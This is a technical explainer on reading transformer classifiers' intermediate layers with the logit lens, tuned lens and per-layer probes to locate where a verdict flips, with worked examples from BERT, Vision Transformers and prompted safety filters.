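# Reading a transformer classifier's intermediate layers to explain why its verdict flips

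## What does it mean for a verdict to flip between layers?

A transformer classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs such as reviews, photographs or messages to a chatbot into a fixed set of labels. The input passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller models and several dozen in large ones. After the last layer, a final step computes a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the classifier's verdict. Researchers can also compute label scores from the representation at an earlier layer, such as layer 6 or layer 10. The verdict sometimes flips between layers, meaning that the highest-scoring label at an earlier layer differs from the final verdict. For example, a film review can score as negative for most of the network and positive at the end.

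Knowing where the label changed helps a developer debug a wrong verdict. If it changed in the last two layers, there is much less of the computation to search than if the change was spread over the whole stack. Knowing this also helps an auditor distinguish a safety filter that ranked "unsafe" highest until the last layers from one that never did. Tests of outputs alone cannot distinguish the two, and they may need different repairs.

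### From an input to a stack of vectors

For text, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most later encoders follow. The model splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special token, [CLS], at the start. Each token becomes a vector, the sum of three learned vectors that represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. The base version has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

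In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied the design to images almost unchanged. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values and maps them linearly to a vector, so that a patch takes the place of a word. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The model puts a class token in front of them, which corresponds to no part of the image and whose starting vector is learned in training.

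Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens and adds in a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. The MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, here a small network with one hidden layer) treats each position separately and transforms what is already there. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what attention adds there and m(ℓ) for what the MLP adds. Then

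h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

and after the last layer, L, the vector is the starting vector plus everything that any block has added to it:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and points out that what a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block removes it. Late layers can therefore overturn an early leader either by cancelling the evidence for it or by leaving that evidence in place and adding more for a different verdict.

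Some models come closer than others to a plain sum of layer outputs. The Vision Transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, before each block and leaves the stream itself unnormalised until the end. BERT normalises after each block, so that a block outputs LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)) (*Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, 2020), which also rescales the contributions of earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, leaves normalisation out of its equations on the ground that, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear map with a single rescaling factor. That seems a fair approximation, but the factor can differ between layers, so comparisons of scores between layers have to allow for it.

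The class token starts as the same vector for every input and gains information about the input only through attention. Label scores computed from it before the first layer are therefore identical for all inputs, so the same label always leads. In a two-label task with balanced verdicts, this label will disagree with the verdict half the time. Counting these disagreements as flips would be a mistake, because they carry no information about any particular input.

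### From the last vector to a label

The output head is the trained map from the final representation to one number per label, called a logit. For BERT, the head is essentially a matrix W with one row per label, which multiplies the final vector h at the [CLS] position. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) gives the whole step as p(c | h) = softmax(Wh). Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. A fine-tuned Vision Transformer does the same with its class token, after one last normalisation. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) interpret each row of the matrix as a prototype of its class, and the logit as a measure of how well the final vector matches that prototype.

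Some heads use several positions. The safety classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses attention to pool the token vectors into one, then applies a linear layer with two outputs, safe and unsafe. Pooling and normalisation of this kind count as part of the head.

A language model prompted to classify uses its next-token head, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, instead of a separate head for labels. The prompt therefore has to turn the next-token prediction into a verdict. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of content filters that Google built this way from its Gemma 2 models. The prompt contains a policy, a user's message, and an instruction to say whether the message violates the policy in an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The filter then compares only the scores of those two words. *OpenPrompt* (2021), which describes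 a software library for prompt-based classification, uses the term "verbalizer" for the component that links label words to labels. The head computes the scores from the vector at the last position of the prompt, because attention in such models runs only backwards and no earlier position can draw on the whole text.

Applying softmax to the logits of only the two verdict words hides how likely the model is to produce either word at all. The result can be a probability of 0.9 for "unsafe" even when the model gives both words together almost no chance of coming next. This is a real possibility at an intermediate layer, where neither word need be a likely continuation. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which covers models that answer U for unsafe or S for safe, applies softmax to those two logits alone but also keeps the full-vocabulary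 probabilities as a check.

With two labels, the two logits reduce to one number. The class margin is the logit of one label minus the logit of its rival, and its sign tells which of them leads. Take labels A and B with logits z(A) and z(B), and let m = z(A) − z(B). Softmax gives

p(A) = exp(z(A)) / (exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z(A)) leaves

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) = sigmoid(m).

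A margin of 0 means a probability of 0.5 for A, a margin of 2 means 0.88, and a margin of −2 means 0.12. ShieldGemma's formula uses log-likelihoods instead of raw logits, but it gives the same result in the setting behind its published results, because each log-likelihood differs from its logit by the same constant, which cancels in the subtraction. With more than two labels, the identity no longer gives the probability of A. The margin still gives the odds of A against B, p(A)/p(B) = exp(m), and A is the verdict only if its margin over every other label is positive.

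### Across layers and between runs

Suppose a 12-layer sentiment classifier labels this invented review positive: "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but I would gladly watch it again." A researcher computes the margin at several depths with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output head, unchanged, to an intermediate layer. The results might look like these invented numbers.

| After layer | Margin, positive minus negative | Probability of "positive" |
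|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 8 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 12 | +1.3 | 0.79 |

The layer trajectory is the sequence of margins. In a single run of one model on one input, "negative" leads at layers 4, 8 and 11 but the final verdict is "positive", so the label flips across layers.

If replacing "gladly" with "never" changes the classifier's verdict to "negative", the verdict has flipped between runs. A smudge on a photograph or fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can also cause this kind of flip. In each case, two complete runs end in different verdicts, but that difference doesn't show the order in which labels led inside either run.

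Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT model for each of the network's 12 layers, using that layer's output to classify film reviews from the IMDb website. The error rate was 11.07% with the first layer and 5.42% with the last. Because these rates differ by 5.65 percentage points, the two models must disagree on at least about 1,400 of the 25,000 test reviews. Those disagreements are flips between separately trained models, and the error rates do not show how often the leading label changed between layers inside any one of the 12 models.

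A flip between runs is convenient to study because the two runs can be compared directly. The reviews with "gladly" and "never" differ by only one word, so a researcher can compare the two runs' vectors at any layer and position and attribute the difference to that word. (A one-for-one swap helps because it keeps the positions aligned.) The researcher can also copy a vector from one run into the other and check whether the verdict changes to match. This is called activation patching.

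A flip between layers happens within a single run, so there is no second run to compare it with. The vector after layer 12 is computed from the vector after layer 8, and the difference between them mixes the change of label with everything else the four layers do to the sentence. Isolating the change requires a second run, for instance on a slightly edited review for which "negative" no longer leads early or "positive" no longer wins.

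### Readable, score-changing, causal

A researcher might use the table above to claim that a label was readable at some layer, that a layer changed the score, or that a layer caused the verdict. Each claim needs different evidence, but papers on the subject often treat evidence that a label was readable at a layer as evidence that the layer caused the verdict.

A label is readable at a layer if some map from the vectors there recovers it reliably, but the rest of the network may not use that information. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Vilas and colleagues may have found something similar in image classifiers. They applied the class matrix to the patch tokens of the last block, which the head normally ignores, and counted the images in which at least one patch ranked the correct class first. For every model they tested on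 ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, the share of such images was higher than the model's accuracy, so some images got the wrong verdict even though a patch ranked the correct class first. The comparison favours the patches somewhat, because an image has dozens of them and only one verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites similar findings for text, where other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector lacks.

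Failure to read a label is even weaker evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of the probes (small classifiers trained on internal vectors) did not train properly. The paper attributes this to the probes and draws no conclusion about what the models' vectors contained. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easy to read early on, but the paper also does not infer from this when the model had committed to it.

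The change a layer makes to the score is the score after that layer minus the score before it. In the invented table, layer 12 moved the margin from −0.2 to +1.3, a change of 1.5 in favour of "positive". A label can be perfectly readable at a layer that contributes nothing to it, because the residual stream carries it through. A large change at one layer may also originate in an earlier one. For example, the last MLP block may only amplify something that attention brought to the class token five layers earlier. The size of the change also depends on the readout, which maps vectors to scores, and a different readout could place the crossing at layer 9.

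Supporting the causal claim requires an intervention. If layer 12 caused the verdict, then changing what it adds, while keeping the input the same, should change the verdict. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the information probes can recover from tokens may differ greatly from what affects the prediction, in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the tokens that covered the objects, yet replacing those tokens had no effect on the prediction. Replacing them in the middle layers flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little there. The final-layer result is less surprising given that, in a classifier whose head uses only the class token, nothing at any other position can influence the verdict after the last attention block.

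Erasing information is another way to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had used from a model's vectors and then measured the model's behaviour. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's task depended on it. A null result should be interpreted cautiously, because, as Barez and colleagues note, behaviour can survive the removal if the network holds a second copy of the information or has another route to the same output.

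## How is the classifier's own output head applied to an earlier layer?

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post describes an experiment on the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 48 layers, each of which produces vectors of 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 produces its output by multiplying the last layer's vector by a matrix with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. nostalgebraist multiplied vectors from earlier layers by the same matrix and found that the results were often sensible guesses at the next token.

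The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes gave words of the right general type, and the guesses improved from there. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the top guess was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". By the middle layers, the final answer usually ranked near the top. One exception in this first account of the logit lens was a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers.

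The output matrix may not produce meaningful results when applied to an earlier layer. nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the matrix would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions in use, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible but doesn't hold for every model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method works poorly on the GPT-Neo and BLOOM model families and on the smallest OPT model, which is why they and others train readouts instead.

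### The calculation

Belrose and colleagues give the clearest definition. The final vector h(L) is the vector after layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it. The model's real logits are

z = W · Norm(h(L)) + b,

where W is the output matrix, Norm is the final normalisation and b is a constant for each label, which some heads leave out. The logit lens sets everything that the later layers add to zero:

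z(ℓ) = W · Norm(h(ℓ)) + b.

The result is the set of scores that the classifier would output if the remaining layers did nothing. These scores are hypothetical because the remaining layers process the input further. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that the lens does not show what the model will output, because later layers may overwrite whatever ranks first.

With two labels, A and B, subtracting one row of W from the other gives the class margin directly:

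m(ℓ) = (w(A) − w(B)) · Norm(h(ℓ)) + b(A) − b(B).

The margin therefore measures how far the normalised vector extends along one fixed direction, plus a constant. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The margin therefore equals S/σ + c, where S depends on the vector and c is the same for every input. If S and c have opposite signs, which label leads can depend on σ. With S = 6 and c = −1, for example, a σ of 4 gives a margin of +0.5 and a σ of 8 gives −0.25. The lens recomputes σ from each layer's vector, and code that skips this step can report the wrong label.

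### Vision transformers

For a Vision Transformer, a researcher takes the class token after layer ℓ, applies the final normalisation and multiplies the result by the class matrix. Vilas and colleagues write the projection as p = E · x, where E is the class matrix and x is the vector of any token after any block. Their formula doesn't show the final normalisation, but a standard Vision Transformer applies it just before the class matrix, so the researcher has to apply it to x as well.

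In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier head to the class token of a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest logit. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on blurred or noisy images. On images with the same kind of corruption, the correct class took the lead at an earlier layer, on average, in the copies than in the original. The effect was larger for blur than for noise. This measure detects late flips poorly because it ignores every layer after the first success. An image whose correct class leads at layer 8 and loses at layer 12 counts the same as one whose correct class leads from layer 8 to the end.

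Some classifiers average all their tokens instead of using a class token. Applying the head to an intermediate layer then requires averaging that layer's tokens before the normalisation and the head. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a particle-physics classifier. At early layers, the head's output hardly separated the two classes, but the paper notes that the information may have been there in a form the head couldn't use.

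### Text encoders

A single matrix is a slight simplification of BERT's head. *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference* (2020) describes the original design as a two-layer network with a tanh function in between. The first of these layers is usually called the pooler. A forum thread, *BertModel.forward() output caveat removed?*, quotes the documentation of Hugging Face's software library on what it does: it takes the last layer's vector at the first token and passes it through a linear layer and then tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Writing P and q for the weights and constants of the pooler, the full head is

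z = W · tanh(P · h + q) + b.

To read layer ℓ, a researcher replaces h with the [CLS] vector from that layer and keeps the rest of the head unchanged. It is easy to skip the pooler by accident, because its input and output both have 768 numbers in the base model, so W accepts either and the code runs without an error. But training fitted W only to the output of tanh. Because of the tanh, the margin is also no longer a simple sum of what each layer added. Where tanh is nearly flat, a large change in the [CLS] vector may hardly move the margin.

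Text encoders that classify by filling in a masked word need similar care. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) points out that the word-prediction heads of BERT and RoBERTa also have two layers with a non-linear step, whereas GPT models use one matrix.

The method also depends on where the model applies normalisation. BERT normalises after each block, so the vector that leaves layer ℓ can go straight into the pooler. The Vision Transformer and GPT-2 leave the residual stream unnormalised, so the vector must first go through the model's final normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, normalises the vector unless it is already the output of a normalisation layer.

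It is also less clear what it would mean for BERT's later layers to do nothing, because BERT normalises the vector after each block. If a researcher reads a 12-layer BERT after layer 8, the usual reading skips the attention and MLP blocks in layers 9 to 12 and also the eight normalisations that follow them, each with its own learned scale and shift. The vector would still pass through those normalisations even if the blocks added zero. Belrose and colleagues say that the logit lens suits models that normalise before each block, so readings from BERT-style encoders probably deserve more caution.

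### Prompted language models

For a language model that answers a classification prompt, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) computes W · Norm(h(ℓ)) at the last position of the prompt, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) uses the same formula for two newer model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. After computing the logits, the researcher keeps only those of the label words and applies softmax to them.

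A label can have several spellings. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that judges whether statements about an image are true. The system adds up the probabilities of five forms of "True", including "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space, and does the same for "False" before comparing the totals. Without this step, a shift in probability from "true" to "True" between two layers could look like a loss of confidence in the label.

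Labels of more than one token are harder to score. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a Llama model that splits SUPPORTS into three tokens (S, UPPORT, S) and REFUTES into two (REF, UTES). The probability of the whole label is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, compute this sum for labels such as "Entailment" and "Not Entailment", then rescale the results so the label probabilities add to one.

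Both papers do this at the model's output, but the same sum works at an intermediate layer. The researcher runs the model on the prompt followed by each label in turn, applies the output head to the layer-ℓ vector just before each of the label's tokens, and adds up those tokens' log-probabilities. The probabilities must be normalised over the full vocabulary. Raw logits are enough only for single-token labels, where the normalising total is the same for every label and cancels in the comparison. The second tokens of SUPPORTS and REFUTES follow different first tokens, so their totals differ.

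Label length can badly distort the result in early layers. If a layer's reading is nearly uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token has a log-probability of about −10.8. SUPPORTS, which has three tokens, then scores about −32.5, and REFUTES, which has two, scores about −21.6. REFUTES therefore leads for every input because it is shorter. The rescaling that Dikaios and colleagues present as a way to make labels of different lengths comparable can't change which label leads, because it divides every label's probability by the same total.

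The simplest way around this is to write the prompt so that every label is one token. Otherwise, researchers can compare only the first tokens. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) found that this works well in practice as long as no two labels start with the same token. When labels do share a first token, the paper uses the shortest prefix that distinguishes them. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports rare cases where the shortcut fails even though the first tokens differ, because the most likely first token belongs to one label and the most likely full label is the other.

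Prompted models can also favour one label regardless of the input. Halawi and colleagues found that, on a test that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" for inputs of both classes. They correct for this by comparing each label's probability with its median over the whole dataset. This correction makes sense for measuring accuracy at each layer. The plain margin is better for explaining a single verdict, because the correction moves the threshold, so the corrected label at the last layer may differ from the one the model actually gave.

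### Checking the reading against the real output

Setting ℓ = L in any of these formulas gives the model's own calculation, so the reading at the last layer must match the classifier's real logits on every input, up to rounding error. Comparing logits is a better check than comparing labels, because a faulty recipe will often still pick the right label. A mismatch usually comes from a simple mistake, such as a missing pooler, a second normalisation, a forgotten constant, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) left on.

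Another common mistake is reading the wrong position when a batch contains prompts of different lengths. Dikaios and colleagues pad the shorter prompts on the left, so the last position always holds the end of the prompt. If the shorter prompts were padded on the right, code that reads the last position would read padding.

The check can pass even when every earlier reading is wrong. Some libraries apply the final normalisation to the last layer's vector before returning it, but return the earlier layers' vectors without it. Code that never applies this normalisation will then match the real output at the last layer but misread every earlier layer.

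A second test catches this in models that normalise before each block. The researcher reruns the model with every block after layer ℓ set to output zero. The model's output should then equal the lens reading at layer ℓ, because Belrose and colleagues define the lens this way.

### A six-layer example

Suppose a six-layer text encoder labels comments as toxic or benign and receives this invented comment: "You absolute monster, you ran the whole marathon in the rain!" Passing the [CLS] vector after layer 4 through the pooler and the output matrix might give logits of 0.9 for "toxic" and −0.5 for "benign", a margin of 1.4. Repeating this at every layer gives the following trajectory, also invented.

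| After layer | Margin, toxic minus benign | Change from previous layer | Probability of "toxic" | Leading label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | | 0.55 | toxic |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.65 | toxic |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | toxic |
| 4 | 1.4 | +0.3 | 0.80 | toxic |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.62 | toxic |
| 6 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.31 | benign |

The leading label is "toxic" in layers 1 to 5 and flips to "benign", the final verdict, at layer 6. Someone who looked only at the leading labels would look for the cause in layer 6.

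Layers 5 and 6 are both candidates for explaining the flip, since the flip at layer 6 shows only where the margin crossed zero. The decline starts at layer 5, which accounts for 0.9 of the total fall of 2.2. If layer 5 had left the margin at 1.4 and layer 6 had still lowered it by 1.3, the margin would have ended at +0.1 and the verdict would have been "toxic". This arithmetic assumes that layer 6 would have behaved the same way after a different layer 5, which may well be false because layer 6 takes the output of layer 5 as its input.

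### Seven vision transformers, read block by block

Vilas and colleagues applied the class matrix at every depth of seven Vision Transformers. Three are standard models. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 cut images into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks, compared with 12 in ViT-B/16. The other four are a model fine-tuned on CIFAR100 (a set of small images in 100 classes), one pre-trained with better labels (MIIL), one with an extra module that aligns its intermediate tokens with the classes (Refinement), and one that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token (GAP). The main experiments used five random images from each class in ImageNet-S.

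They measure how well a token identifies the correct class by sorting all the classes by logit and finding the position of the correct one, counting from 0. With |C| for the number of classes, the class identifiability score is

r = 1 − position / |C|.

The score ranges from near 0, when the correct class ranks last, to 1, when it ranks first. In all seven models, the mean score rose over the blocks for both class tokens and patch tokens, although the patch tokens varied more.

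This rise is good evidence that the class matrix can extract some class information from the earlier blocks, but it is much weaker evidence about flips. With 1,000 classes, a correct class in second place scores 0.999 and one in 101st place still scores 0.9, so falling from first to second lowers the score by only 0.001. The average can also rise even if the correct class led and then lost its lead on some images.

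For the last block, Vilas and colleagues also report stricter figures that count only first places.

| Model | Patch tokens that rank the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
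| GAP | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR100 | 90.35% | not reported | not reported |

The CIFAR100 model has the highest rate in the first column, but it also has far fewer classes to choose from. The GAP model has the lowest rate, even though it is the only one whose verdict depends directly on the patch tokens. Its head is applied to the average of those tokens, which can favour the correct class even when nearly half of the individual tokens rank another class first. This is a good reason to average the tokens before applying the head to an earlier layer, as the model does at its final layer.

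The gap between the last two columns is an estimate of how many images the model misclassifies even though one of their patches ranks the correct class first. For ViT-B/32 the gap is 13.87 percentage points, or about three quarters of the model's errors, if both figures cover the same images. The true share may be higher but not lower, because the subtraction assumes that every correctly classified image has such a patch.

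Vilas and colleagues also tested where the patch tokens of ViT-B/32 get this information. When they blocked attention between patches, the share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference. The patches evidently build up the class information by exchanging it with each other rather than copying it from the class token. Background patches contribute too. When they removed every patch that showed the object, 38.68% of the remaining patches still ranked the correct class first, down from 56.24%.

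Finally, they compared the class matrix with linear probes, training a separate probe for each layer and token position of ViT-B/32 on ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes recovered the correct class more often than the class matrix did. To test whether the probes also tracked what the network relied on, Vilas and colleagues removed image patches in order of probe score and measured the model's accuracy after each removal. The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches affected the model's accuracy, whereas the scores from their own method did.

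The comparison with the probes is not entirely fair. For their own method, Vilas and colleagues ranked the patches by the gradient-based importance scores behind their image maps, not by how well each patch identified the class. These scores estimate how much the class token would gain from attending more to a patch. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from the gradient rather than from using the model's own matrix instead of a trained one.

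## What changes when a readout is trained for each layer?

The logit lens can misread a layer that stores label information in different directions from the last layer, so researchers also fit a separate readout to each layer. A per-layer probe replaces the head with a small new classifier. The tuned lens keeps the head and trains a map from each layer's vectors to the head's input. The Jacobian lens also keeps the head but calculates its map from the network's derivatives. These readouts measure different things, so the same vector can score as "positive" under one and "negative" under another without either being wrong.

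### Per-layer probes and their targets

To build a probe for layer ℓ, a researcher runs the classifier on n inputs, saves the class-token vector h from that layer each time, and fits a logistic regression to the saved vectors. The classifier itself stays frozen. The probe's margin for input i is

s(i) = w · h(i) + b,

and the fit chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y(i) log sigmoid(s(i)) + (1 − y(i)) log(1 − sigmoid(s(i))) ] + λ‖w‖².

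The target y(i) is 1 for one label and 0 for the other. The bracket is the log-probability that the probe gives to the target, and the last term penalises large weights. Fitting one probe per layer gives a trajectory of margins for each input.

The formula doesn't specify y. If y is the true label, the loss is lowest when sigmoid(s) equals the real chance of "positive" given the vector. The probe's accuracy then measures how much information about the true label a linear rule can extract from the layer, which may be more than the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of inputs and a probe at layer 8 is right on 95%. With two labels, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they must disagree on between 5% and 15% of inputs. A probe that was always right would disagree on every input the classifier got wrong. Each disagreement would look like a flip between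 layer 8 and the verdict, even if nothing in the classifier had ever favoured the other label.

When a probe is trained to predict the classifier's own verdicts, its accuracy measures how predictable the decision is from that layer. These targets are better for explaining a verdict, including a wrong one, and they require no human labels. If the probe at layer 6 matches 97% of verdicts on new inputs, the decision is largely predictable by layer 6, though the classifier may not have made it there. The remaining 3% appear as flips. Some may be real reversals, but others will be borderline inputs where any probe would often guess wrong, so a flip from a probability of 0.99 is more worth investigating than a flip from 0.55. The 97% should also be compared with a baseline, because if 95% of comments get the verdict "benign", a probe that always answers "benign" matches 95% of verdicts.

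### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A common objection to probes is that a flexible one, given enough examples, can learn the task on its own, so its accuracy reflects the probe's training more than what the layer has computed. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task assigns each distinct word a fixed random tag, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

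Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes on part-of-speech tagging, with similar accuracy. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which, multi-layer probes were more accurate, and redesigning them raised their selectivity but slightly reduced their accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, often failed to raise selectivity. For a two-label classifier, these results support using a plain logistic regression with a penalty.

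The control task needs adapting for whole documents. If each film review gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new reviews, so accuracy on the control task will be about 50% however flexible the probe is. To be useful, the random labels need to be tied to something that appears in both the training and test data, as words do. A researcher could give all reviews of the same film the same random label, which would show how much the probe gains just from recognising the film.

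*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in this way. Its probes predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every vector at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, which is good evidence that they detect more than position. Their selectivity averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

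Control tasks have their own weakness, which is that low selectivity is ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that extracts part-of-speech tags by prompting a model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation. A word's vector usually identifies the word, and the word's identity determines its random tag, so a high control score may partly reflect information already in the vector. High selectivity is more informative, but it doesn't show that later layers use what the probe found, a limitation shared by the image-classifier probes of Vilas and colleagues.

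### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens by repairing the logit lens in two steps. If the later layers add roughly the same non-zero vector to every input, the logit lens gives the head a vector unlike anything it saw in training, so the first repair adds a learned constant t(ℓ) to stand in for them. The second deals with a gradual change in how the vectors vary from layer to layer, including a few dimensions with very large values that appear only at some depths. A learned matrix A(ℓ) converts each layer's directions into those of the last layer. The full readout is

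z(ℓ) = W · Norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + t(ℓ)) + b.

Training adjusts only A(ℓ) and t(ℓ), which together make an affine map, and leaves the model's own normalisation and output matrix fixed. The map starts as the identity, so training starts from the logit lens. The target is the model's full final distribution p, and the loss is the average KL divergence between p and the lens's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

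summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match. Because the target is the model's own output, the lens gains nothing by learning facts about the truth that the model doesn't express, which is the temptation for probes trained on true labels.

With two labels and a linear head, training the lens comes close to training the probe described above. If p is the final probability of label A and q is the lens's probability, the KL divergence is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) plus terms that contain only p and so are fixed. This expression is the logistic-regression loss with the final probability as the target. The large matrix A(ℓ) also matters much less than its size suggests, because the margin depends on h(ℓ) only through one direction, A(ℓ)ᵀ(w(A) − w(B)), apart from the division by σ in the normalisation.

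Belrose and colleagues avoid training a new head for each layer because a language model's head is so large. But for a two-label classifier with vectors of 768 numbers, a new head is much smaller than the tuned lens's matrix, with 1,536 weights instead of 589,824. A probe fitted to the classifier's final probabilities therefore seems the better choice for such a classifier. The tuned lens makes more sense for prompted language models, but it is trained on general text, so low average loss doesn't guarantee that the margin between "Yes" and "No" is accurate on safety prompts.

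### How well the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families of language models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on the true next token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. A base model's lens may therefore also work on a safety filter built from that model, although the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

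"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures a readout's bias by averaging its probabilities over many positions and computing the KL divergence between that average and the final layer's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers with the logit lens and much lower with the tuned lens. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

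This bias is why they warn against treating a logit-lens trajectory as a belief that changes with the evidence. A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because it would then already have moved them. The logit lens breaks this rule, because anyone who knows that it underrates certain tokens at an early layer can expect their probabilities to rise, on average, in later layers.

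The same problem can create flips in a two-label classifier. Suppose verdicts on film reviews split evenly, but the logit-lens margin at layer 8 averages −1.5. Most positive reviews will then read as "negative" at layer 8 and "positive" at the end, and we can predict this from the average alone. A probe fitted to the final probabilities avoids this kind of drift, because choosing the constant b to minimize its loss makes the average of sigmoid(s) equal the average final probability on the training data. Predictable drift can still remain within a group of inputs, such as long reviews.

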